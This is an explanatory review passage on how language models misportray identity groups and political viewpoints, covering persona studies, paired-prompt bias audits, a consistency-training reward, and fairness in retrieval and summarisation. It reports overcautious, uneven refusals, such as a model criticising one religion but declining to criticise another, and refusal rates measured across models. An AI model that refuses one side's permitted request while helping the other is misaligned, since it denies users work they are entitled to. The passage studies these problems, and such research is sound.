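To find out whether a portrayal is accurate, researchers need to ask the people it portrays. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did so in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they compared how members, outsiders imitating members, and four language models answered the same questions. The models, which dated from 2023 and included GPT-4, were told to speak from that identity's perspective, and each gave 100 answers per identity.

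The researchers measured similarity in six ways, so a study with one question and four models has 24 comparisons per identity. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders than to the members.

| Identity | What is it like to be this person in America? | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
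| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to outsiders in most comparisons for women (26 of 48) and Generation Z (27 of 48). The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The finding therefore applies to certain groups and questions, and the counts don't show how large the differences were. In one answer that illustrates the problem, GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes someone's view of immigration this way.

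Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how seldom people state their identity when they write online. A phrase like "a blind person" therefore often comes from someone writing about blind people. When the researchers replaced the label with names that suggest a Black man or woman, the answers usually moved closer to what members of the group had written.

The models' answers for a group also varied less than the answers its members gave, an effect called flattening. This held for all four models on nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically used only three points. The models often wrote that nonbinary people struggle because others ignore their pronouns, while one human participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Making GPT-4's choice of words more random didn't help much, because it began to write nonsense before its answers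 became as varied in meaning as people's.

The researchers attribute flattening to a training method that rewards the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful, because a model trained perfectly this way would give each answer as often as it appears in the training text. Later training is at least as plausible a cause.

A model can also leave out the variation within a single person's views. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had a model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science. The simulated answers were close to the real ones on average, but the simulated positions were more coherent than real people's. A real physicist might be certain that electrons exist and also expect today's best theories to be largely refuted. A reply that turns a view into a consistent doctrine can leave out doubts that many of its holders have.

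### Results from 2026

Newer studies disagree on how strongly a stated identity affects a model's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models from the Claude and Llama families answered survey questions as different kinds of people. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but appeared to explain 60 to 69 per cent in the models. The paper concludes that models stereotype groups rather than flatten them.

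"Flatten" has a different meaning there, namely making groups look alike. The result is compatible with the flattening that Wang and colleagues found within groups, and that kind of flattening could even produce it. The share of variation that politics explains is

B / (B + W),

where B is the variation between political groups and W the variation within them. If B is 1 and W is 9, the share is 10 per cent. If a model keeps B at 1 but cuts W to 0.67, the share rises to 60 per cent, although the groups are no further apart than before. For confidence in banks, the share rose from 1.5 per cent to as much as 67 per cent. To explain that, W would have to shrink by more than 99 per cent, so the model may have exaggerated the gap between the groups as well.

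*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not reliably towards the real group's opinions. If the answers were 20 points away from the true survey result, a new identity would move them by less than 0.4 points. The studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "machine bias", in which the groups that models favour vary arbitrarily by model and topic. A developer who told every model to tone down group differences would therefore improve some portrayals and worsen others.

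### Speaking as someone and describing their view

All these persona studies arguably test something other than a multi-perspective answer. They ask a model to speak as a person, while a reply to "What are the main views on home education?" describes positions in the third person. An identity also differs from a viewpoint, since blind people, for example, have many opinions about immigration. Some faults arise only in role-play, such as the greeting "Hey girl!", which GPT-4 used when speaking as a Black woman but would be unlikely to use in a list of positions. Writing in the third person also makes it easy to mention disagreement within a group, because the model can write that some home educators want inspections and others don't.

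However, the model draws on the same training text whether it imitates a group's members or describes them in the third person. If outsiders wrote much of the text about a group, a description could resemble that text even more than an imitation does, because outsiders also write in the third person. Of the personas Cheng and colleagues tested, the conservative one is closest to a viewpoint, and it was among the most exaggerated in both of their settings.

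One experiment, by Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), compared role-play with ordinary prompting among 4,955 participants. GPT-4's political messages were about equally persuasive whether or not it impersonated a party's language and beliefs. But a message can persuade the public without resembling what the party's supporters think. The persona studies are a good reason to test third-person descriptions, but they can't show how often those descriptions are inaccurate. Researchers could find out by having a model state the same view both in persona and in the third person, then asking people who hold that view to rate each version.

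### Keeping views apart

Even if a model has accurate information about a view, it may mix in material from other views. PerspectiveBench, which Kim and Kim (2026) introduced in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, tests whether models can stay within one perspective. It has 1,024 questions based on textbooks in physics, biology and history. Each "perspective" is one of several correct ways to explain something. For example, a question might ask for an economic explanation of the fall of Rome, and the answer should leave out military and religious causes.

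A question has 5.24 possible explanations on average, of which 2.16 belong to the requested perspective. The researchers use the explanations that belong as the reference set and report recall and precision, which earlier sections call coverage and validity. The models date from 2025. On questions that needed only one step of explanation, GPT-5 had a recall of 92.5 per cent but a precision of 44.4 per cent. Its answers included nearly everything the user wanted, along with much that the user had not asked for. Including every possible explanation would give an average precision of 41.4 per cent.

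The researchers then gave the models the facts for the requested perspective. In a further test, they also told the models to leave other perspectives out.

| Model | Recall, with facts | Precision, with facts | Precision, with facts and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.8% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 47.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.9% | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.6% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

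The instruction helped only GPT-5, and only slightly. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5's precision was 48.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting and 43.7 per cent at the high one.

An LLM judge decided which explanations each answer contained, and people agreed with it on 82.7 per cent of the decisions they checked. Kim and Kim did not test human experts, so we don't know what precision a careful writer would achieve. A historian, for example, might find it hard to explain Rome's economic troubles without mentioning the army that taxes paid for.

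These results suggest that models may also mix views when they present several in one answer. This is an inference, since PerspectiveBench asks for one perspective at a time and deals with explanations, not opinions. In the reply on home education, the parents' case might include a reminder that critics worry about friendships, or it might rest on exam results, which matter more to the parents' opponents than to the parents. The risk could be smaller in a reply with several views, because the critics' worries have their own paragraph. It could also be larger, because the model writes that paragraph in the same reply and may repeat parts of it in the parents' case.

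Precision could directly measure whether a reply states a view as its holders would. For each view, researchers would list the reasons its supporters give, then calculate what share of the reasons the reply attributes to them are on that list. If a paragraph on home educators gives four reasons and only two are on their list, its precision is 0.50, even if the whole reply includes every reason on both sides. A reason that both sides share should count for both. For example, home educators and their critics may both want children to have friends.

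## Comparing how a model treats opposing sides

People who hold a view can often tell from a single answer that a model has misstated it. Unequal treatment is harder to notice because it shows only when someone compares answers, and each may look reasonable by itself. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When they asked it to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, including the cover-up of sexual abuse and a part in colonialism. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack a whole religion and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Read separately, the first answer might seem helpful and the second careful.

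Researchers send the same model paired prompts, which are two matching requests from opposite political sides. Economists test employers in a similar way, by sending out identical job applications under different names. A model's answers also vary by chance, so uneven answers to one pair prove little, and an audit needs many pairs.

### Anthropic's evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs, which combine 150 political topics with nine types of task. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, evaluating the evidence for a claim and telling a funny story. One pair, for example, concerns the healthcare policies of Democrats and Republicans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

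- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, either with a qualification such as "however" or by presenting its views.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
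| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first gave 28 per cent as Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives and corrected it to 35 per cent eleven days later.

Even-handedness is different from including opposing views. Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 were almost equally even-handed, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views 12 percentage points more often. A model that wrote equally good essays for both sides, without mentioning the other side in either, would get a perfect score for even-handedness and zero for opposing perspectives.

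Leaving out the other side may be what the user wants in a persuasive essay, but it would be a fault if the user asked for an evaluation of the evidence. The published percentages combine both kinds of task, so they don't show how often a model leaves out a view that belonged in the answer. A brief "although" can also count as acknowledging the other side, even if the answer doesn't cover that side's viewpoints.

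The models also differed in their system prompts. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included an instruction to be even-handed. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with a similar instruction.

More recent Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position, so it is weak evidence about answers that survey a debate. Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more safeguards, acknowledged opposing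 perspectives more often than any other recent Claude model when run with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product.

### Why two graders disagreed about Llama 4

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. Claude and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92 per cent of pairs and differed most over Llama 4. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes the disagreement over Llama 4 to two kinds of pair that Claude graded as uneven but GPT-5 sometimes graded as even-handed. In one kind, an answer sounded helpful and neutral but did little more than say that the issue was complex. In the other, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure.

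Claude's stricter reading is more useful for detecting unequal treatment, because an answer that avoids the request gives that side nothing. But the disagreement means Llama's 66 per cent partly reflects how Claude interpreted the instructions.

Agreement of 92 per cent is also only about 10 points above chance, because most pairs pass. The six models passed on about 90 per cent of pairs on average, and two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In a similar test with human graders, Anthropic found 85 per cent agreement. If those people also passed about 90 per cent of pairs, their agreement was only about 3 points above chance. Models may apply the criterion more consistently than people do, but it's hard to tell whether they apply it correctly when people disagree about what counts as even-handed.

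### OpenAI's category of asymmetric coverage

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

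1. dismissing the user's viewpoint;
2. amplifying the user's political stance;
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own;
4. asymmetric coverage;
5. refusing a political question without good reason.

An answer has asymmetric coverage if it stresses one perspective or omits others on a matter with several legitimate viewpoints, unless the user asked for a one-sided explanation. This criterion captures omission and wrong weight more directly than even-handedness does, and the exception avoids penalising a model for writing the essay that a user wanted. But the grader has no reference set of viewpoints to compare answers with, so it may miss any view that it would also have left out.

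Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common kinds of bias, along with personal opinions and amplifying the user's stance. Overall bias scores were low, at 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30 per cent lower for the GPT-5 models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect on the models' objectivity.

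That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative versions are often different questions. On immigration, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is what an open border would cost. Good answers to these two questions would include different views.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political (an invented figure), 0.01 per cent of all answers would be a tenth of the political ones.

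### Asking people to judge the slant

Model Slant (Westwood et al., 2025), the source of OvertonBench's political questions, had Americans judge the models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left.

Readers' ratings of slant show how answers come across to them, which an LLM judge can only estimate. But readers may not notice a missing view. If an answer about abortion describes two opposing sides in an even tone and leaves out people who would allow it only early in pregnancy, many readers would probably call it neutral. A low slant rating is therefore little evidence of good coverage. The correlation between slant and OvertonScore was too uncertain to show how they are related.

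### A larger catalogue of unequal treatment

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, wanted to detect bias in answers that don't openly take a position. They began with a taxonomy of 38 techniques in seven categories: information selection, framing and emphasis, wording, causes and blame, sources, rhetorical deflection, and double standards of evidence. Except for false balance, the table lists the techniques in the taxonomy that most affect which views an answer includes and how much weight they get. The examples are about the imaginary plan to close Mill Street to cars.

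| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | The answer cites only the 3 similar streets, out of 20, where trade fell |
| Spotlighting outcomes | It describes the cost of the plan at length and omits the cleaner air |
| Nut-picking | It presents a resident who wants to abolish all cars as a typical supporter |
| Selective sourcing | It draws on three planners and no shopkeepers |
| Burying information | It mentions disabled drivers in the middle of a long paragraph about parking |
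| Undercutting by conjunction | "The air improved, but traders remain worried" |

| Asymmetric scepticism | It asks for long-term studies from supporters but accepts opponents' claims as they are |
| Weaponised nuance | It calls the matter complex only when the evidence favours the plan |

These techniques are evidence of bias when a model repeatedly uses them against one side but not the other. A single "but" doesn't show bias, since every writer uses the word.

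Phan and colleagues paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked the model to describe each subject separately as good, bad, right and wrong, using five templates such as "Argue that {entity} is {valence}". This gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers.

An LLM judge reads both answers in a pair and scores the difference in treatment as none, slight or frequent bias. The average, as a percentage, is the model's Sentiment Consistency, and a higher score means less bias. A model with slight bias in every pair would presumably score 50 per cent. A second judge reads each answer separately and scores it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The average of those scores is the model's Helpfulness Consistency.

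The second name is misleading because the score measures how fully a model does what users ask. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other in every pair averages 50 per cent, the same as a model that half-helps both. Only the sentiment judge compares the sides.

Phan and colleagues report both scores because a model can do well on either one by taking a shortcut. For example, a model can treat the two sides alike by being equally unhelpful to both. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had a Sentiment Consistency of 48.6 per cent, higher than any of the newer commercial models in the table below, but a Helpfulness Consistency of only 24.4 per cent.

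| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |

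Newer models did not consistently score higher. The average of the two scores fell from 64.7 per cent for GPT-5 to 43.0 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2 for GPT-5.5.

These results are much worse than Anthropic's mainly because the tests differ. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's evaluation, on which GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent and the untrained Qwen model 82 per cent. Anthropic's graders assess whether both sides got comparable help, while the sentiment judge checks for any of 38 techniques. Anthropic had warned that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass it. A claim that a model is "90 per cent even-handed" therefore means little without the name of the test.

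The wording of the request also affects consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast had a Sentiment Consistency of 71.0 per cent when the prompt told it to argue for a claim, but 18.0 per cent when the prompt was "Tell me how {valence} {entity} is". One explanation is that an instruction to argue makes the task clear, while the vaguer request lets the model accept the premise for one subject and dispute it for the other.

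### Training on the two scores

The first and last rows of the results table show Alibaba's open Qwen3-14B before and after what Phan and colleagues call Political Consistency Training. From Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, they chose about 500 topics with a clear left and right side in US or Western politics, then made two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how bad [a position] is", and the other contains open requests of the form "Tell me about [a topic]".

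For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote two sample answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. During training, Gemini compared the Qwen model's answer with these samples and gave it a bias score b from 1 (left) to 5 (right), where 3 is the midpoint. It also gave a basic helpfulness score a from 0 to 2. One-sided requests received only a helpfulness score h, from 0 to 5. The reward is

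r = r_help(h) for a one-sided request,

r = r_bias(b) × r_aux(a) for an open request.

For h from 0 to 5, r_help is −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2, so it is positive only when the model gives substantial help. For an open request, r_bias is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. The other factor, r_aux, is 0 for a broken answer, 1 for "fence-sitting" and 3 for a properly helpful answer.

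| Answer to an open request | r_bias | r_aux | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The training multiplied the factors, so balance can't make up for a useless answer. If it had added them, a balanced but broken answer and a helpful but strongly slanted one would both have scored 4.

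The training also improved the model on tasks outside its own test, raising its score on Anthropic's evaluation from 82 to 98 per cent. It changed the policies the model preferred as well, moving it from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where simulated versions of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump score −11.4 and 9.7. A developer who wanted only to equalise the treatment of two sides would therefore have changed the model's political preferences too.

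### Whether the two topics are equivalent

A difference between two answers is evidence of bias only if the two requests deserve the same treatment. Some of the 50 pairs fit this assumption well, such as Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz, two US senators from opposing parties. Others don't, such as "systemic racism" and "rugged individualism". Many conservatives admire rugged individualism, but people on the left use "systemic racism" for something they condemn. A model would do well on this pair by arguing with equal enthusiasm that each is good, though hardly anyone on either side wants an argument for systemic racism.

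The evidence for two sides can also be unequal. Another pair is veganism and the carnivore diet, and if researchers know more about the health effects of one than the other, requests for evidence that each is good should produce answers of different strength. A judge that looks for differences in hedging could mistake this for asymmetric scepticism. A model that learned to remove the difference would create false balance, which is also one of the 38 techniques. The judge's instructions include both asymmetric scepticism and false balance, but a judge can distinguish them only if it knows the state of the evidence on each topic.

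Anthropic's pairs avoid part of this problem because both prompts concern the same issue, but one party's healthcare plan may still have more published research behind it than the other's.

An auditor could test for these effects by asking people from both sides which pairs they consider comparable and leaving out the rest. For factual requests, experts could also record the strength of the evidence for each side, so the judge compares each answer with the evidence as well as with the other answer.

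### When models judge other models

Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 as the judge for the main results, then repeated the evaluation with three other judges. The trained Qwen model had the highest average under all four, so its lead doesn't depend on one judge. But its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2 per cent under DeepSeek V4 Pro to 61.5 per cent under GPT-5.5.

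The judges agree on which model comes first but not on the order of the rest, although the paper concludes that the ranking is preserved across judges. Among the six commercial models, GPT-5.5 had the best average when it judged itself, but came fourth under each of the other three judges. The gaps were small, so this may not be favouritism, but it is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

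Agreement between judges can't rule out a bias they share. If all four learned from similar text, they might all treat one side's vocabulary as neutral. The sample answers that define the midpoint could also be biased. Phan and colleagues checked that the left and right samples differed clearly, and 97.6 per cent of Gemini's pairs did. But if the right-wing sample is more extreme than the left-wing one, the midpoint lies too far to the right, and a model trained to aim for it will learn the same error. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that people could write the samples instead.

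Sentiment Consistency also needs a baseline, because two answers to an identical prompt will differ a little in tone and detail. To measure it, a judge could compare two answers to the same prompt about gun control, one labelled as the left-coded topic and the other as the right-coded topic. Any bias it found would come from chance or from the labels. Without this baseline, it's hard to say how much of GPT-5.5's shortfall from 100 per cent is political.

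### Positions outside the pair

Two-sided audits can't detect a missing third position. A model that argued equally well for and against car-free streets could get a perfect score without mentioning the residents who want them with exemptions. OvertonBench's political questions averaged far more than two opinion groups each, though some groups had only one member.

The choice of topics further hides the problem. Phan and colleagues filtered out issues without a clear left and right side in US or Western politics, so the training data would not have included a dispute between three religious communities or within one party. They acknowledge that the method needs adapting for other countries and suggest using topics from multi-party systems. New topics would not be enough, because five parties make ten possible pairs on every issue, and a single left-right scale cannot show how a party differs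 on some other dimension.

The reward has a similar limitation. An answer that sets out the left and right positions fairly should get a bias score of 3, but an answer that argues only for a compromise between them might get the same score. Either would then earn the full 12 points if the judge found it helpful, so a model trained on this reward could learn either to present several views or to argue only for centrist ones.

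### The penalty on fence-sitting

The evaluation's helpfulness judge lowers an answer's score for "both-sidesing" and for splitting a one-sided request into arguments for and against. This is fair when a user wants help with a debate speech. "Tell me how bad immigration reform is" is more ambiguous, because the user may want an assessment and have worded the request badly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6 per cent for helpfulness when instructed to argue, but 38.9 per cent when the prompt began "Tell me how". It may have treated the second form as a question and included the other side.

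This conflict appeared when Opus 4.7 was given the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, which includes an instruction to be even-handed. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent, so the average barely changed. Phan and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting alone doesn't remove hidden bias. But the system prompt encourages Claude to represent several perspectives, and the helpfulness judge counts extensive discussion of other perspectives as a fault. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because Claude followed the instruction as Anthropic intended.

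The risk to multi-perspective answers is greater in training, because "Tell me about [a topic]" is an open request. Suppose a model responds to "Tell me about gun control" by fairly setting out five positions without choosing between them. The answer earns 12 points if the judge classifies it as helpful, but only 4 if the judge classifies it as fence-sitting. In the second case, a slightly slanted answer that commits to a position could earn 6 and beat the fair list.

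Some evidence suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. On Anthropic's evaluation, 39 per cent of the Qwen model's answers acknowledged opposing perspectives before training, and 43 per cent did afterwards. But that measure can't distinguish a passing "although" from a full account of another view, and none of the 1,000 pairs includes a request for the main views on an issue. Researchers could ask the model for the main views before and after training and compare how the two answers cover them.

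## When the views come from retrieved sources

Many assistants search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. Searching can turn up views that the model would not have produced by itself, but it can also exclude views before the model starts writing.

### Three places to lose a view

Suppose a parent asks such an assistant, "Should our school ban phones?", and people have defended eight viewpoints on this online. The assistant first turns the question into a search query, such as "do phone bans improve grades". That query misses the viewpoints that parents need to be able to reach their children and that schools should teach self-control, because neither is about grades.

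A search program then ranks the pages, and the assistant reads only the first five. It misses two more viewpoints further down the list, including that of a mother whose diabetic son checks his blood sugar on his phone. One of the five pages quotes a teacher who would support a ban if someone else enforced it, but the assistant's summary lists her simply as a supporter.

The answer now contains three of the eight viewpoints, so its coverage is 3/8, or about 0.38. Measuring against only the four viewpoints in the five retrieved pages would give 3/4, or 0.75. Checking an answer against only the assistant's own sources therefore misses any viewpoints that the query and the ranking left out.

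### What search programs return

To measure the perspectives lost in ranking, Chen and Choi collected 3,208 contested questions from a debate website, a set of opposing arguments, and US opinion surveys (*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, 2024). Each question has a list of 2.3 perspectives on average. Most lists contain one supporting and one opposing statement, so the test mainly checks whether both stances are retrieved, rather than a wider range of viewpoints.

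The measure, MRecall@5, scores the first five passages that a search program returns, each about 100 words long. The score is 1 if the passages together contain every perspective on the list, or any five if the list has more than five, and 0 otherwise. Five passages that all support a phone ban therefore score 0, the same as five passages about something else.

The table gives the average score of the best program on each collection of texts. The last column shows how often every perspective appeared in a much larger pool of passages, the top 100 from each of several other programs.

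| Collection | All perspectives in the first five passages | All perspectives in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Sphere, a large snapshot of the web | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Pages found through Google | 35.4% | 81.0% |

Both sides were usually available on the web, but the programs ranked one of them too low. But the pooled figures are probably too high. A language model judged whether each passage contained a perspective, and its published scores imply that more than a third of its matches were wrong by human labels. In a pool of several hundred passages, a single wrong match can make a missing perspective count as found. Wikipedia's much lower figure suggests that such errors don't fully explain the high figures for the web.

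When Chen and Choi used one side's position as the query, the retrieval programs returned more passages that agreed with it. Even with the original questions, when a program found only one side, it was usually the supporting side. A slanted question can therefore affect an answer both by changing which pages the assistant reads and by influencing the model that reads them.

Chen and Choi tried two remedies. One penalised passages that resembled those already chosen, and the other had GPT-4 suggest several perspectives and searched for each. With a program called Contriever on the web snapshot, the first remedy raised the score from 30.6 to 33.6 per cent, and the second raised it to 33.7 per cent. The first helped in four of the eight combinations of program and collection, and the second in six. The first can still choose passages that express the same view in different words, while the second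 is limited to the perspectives GPT-4 suggests.

### Popular posts and chance

Search results can also change from one run to the next. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's discussions and combines what it finds into one answer. They submitted 10,000 requests for advice or support three times each. Two runs used exactly the same posts in 41.8 per cent of cases for questions from large communities and 24.6 per cent for questions from smaller ones. For the large communities, the answers were nearly identical 90 per cent of the time when the posts matched, but almost never when they differed. Two people who ask the same question a few hours apart may therefore read different views because of the search, even if the model summarises consistently.

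The researchers based every question on a real Reddit post, so they knew of at least one relevant source for each. The tool found that post for 36 per cent of the questions from large communities, and more often when the post had more votes. Within a discussion, it favoured prominent comments and formal, directive language over personal experience. The summary then removed much of the remaining first-person language. For example, the diabetic boy's mother might have written, "My son's phone alarm woke us when his sugar dropped." The summary "some pupils need phones for medical reasons" would include her position but leave out the experience behind it.

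### Comparing the summary with its sources

Summarising can lose a view even when the search has found it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, measured this by comparing each group's share of the source text with its share of the summary. With r groups, the average shortfall is

U = (1/r) Σ max(0, sᵥ − tᵥ),

where sᵥ is group v's share of the sources and tᵥ its share of the summary. They also used a pass mark, under which a summary is unfair if any group gets less than 80 per cent of its share of the sources. Here is how an invented summary about phone bans would score.

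| Group | Share of sources | Minimum share to pass | Share of summary | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a ban | 60% | 48% | 70% | 0 |
| Against a ban | 30% | 24% | 25% | 5 points |
| For a ban with exemptions | 10% | 8% | 5% | 5 points |

Under ratio fairness, the average shortfall is 10/3 = 3.3 points, and the summary fails because the third group gets 5 per cent instead of at least 8. Under equal fairness, each group should get a third of the summary, so the average shortfall would be 12.2 points.

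GPT-4's summaries failed the ratio standard 39 per cent of the time for restaurant reviews, 75 per cent for Amazon product reviews and 80 per cent for tweets about the 2016 US election. Summaries written by people did no better than GPT-3.5's. The standard is hard to meet when there are many small groups. Each Amazon summary covered eight reviews, grouped by star rating, so the only three-star review in a set, if of average length, would have to make up 10 per cent of the summary. Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt reduced GPT-3.5's failure rate on the election tweets only from 72.7 to 67.0 per cent.

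*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on summarising groups of news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The models gave too little space to centrist material, and the largest model in a family was often not the fairest. Prompts that asked for fairness had mixed effects. In all three model families, they made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles, so a request for balance may make an answer vaguer.

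The study's ratio score is less direct than Zhang and colleagues' measure because it uses a classifier's confidence that a summary leans left, right or centre as the share of the summary that leans that way. But a classifier's confidence that a text leans left can be 90 per cent even when only a few of the text's sentences do.

Models also represent minority views less well when every source is an individual's opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports this result for summaries that 18 models wrote from 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. A model trained as a judge scored the summaries. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with individual human ratings, though this was higher than for any of the general-purpose models tried as judges.

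### Sources that an answer lists but hardly uses

A long list of links can make an answer look broader than it is. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 ordinary search queries to five systems and checked how far each cited source supported the claims in a sample of the answers. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, social media and forum pages supported 22 percentage points less of the text than the average source for the same query. For sources with a negative tone, the gap was 14 points. If a forum is the only place where parents complain about a phone ban, an answer could link to it without including their complaints.

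GPT-4o-mini also used 40 per cent fewer hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it could search. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 60 per cent, compares GPT-4o-mini without search to Google's system, which runs on a different model, so search may not be the only cause. Most of the queries were factual, and the effect on contested questions could differ.

### Claims that some of the sources contradict

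An answer can cite a source for every claim and still ignore the sources that disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure to detect this:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with each source separately, and labels the source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it.

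The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims in conflict. The second, CS-R, is the average over all claims of

c / (s + c),

where s is the number of supporting sources and c the number of contradicting ones. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer says that everyone should get vaccinated, and two sources support this while two mention exceptions. CS-R for the claim is 2/4 = 0.5. If the answer adds that people with certain severe allergies are an exception, all four sources support at least part of the claim, and the score falls to 0.

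The method correctly identified whether a claim was in conflict in 93.5 per cent of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting sources on 100 contested topics and asked for a short report on each. Some prompts told the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and others gave detailed rules for doing so. The table shows the share of claims in conflict.

| Model | No request for balance | Brief request | Detailed rules |
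|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance barely changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen's worse. The reports may still have become less one-sided. A model that follows the rules might write, "One study found that grades rose. Another found no change." The method treats these as two claims, each contradicted by a source, so this fair account could score as badly as two one-sided claims. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened with the detailed rules.

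Telling a model which of its claims conflicted and asking it to answer again worked better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for a prompt that only asked it to consider the evidence. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points. TruthfulQA questions have correct answers, so the gains may not carry over to disputes about values.

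### How often answer engines give one side

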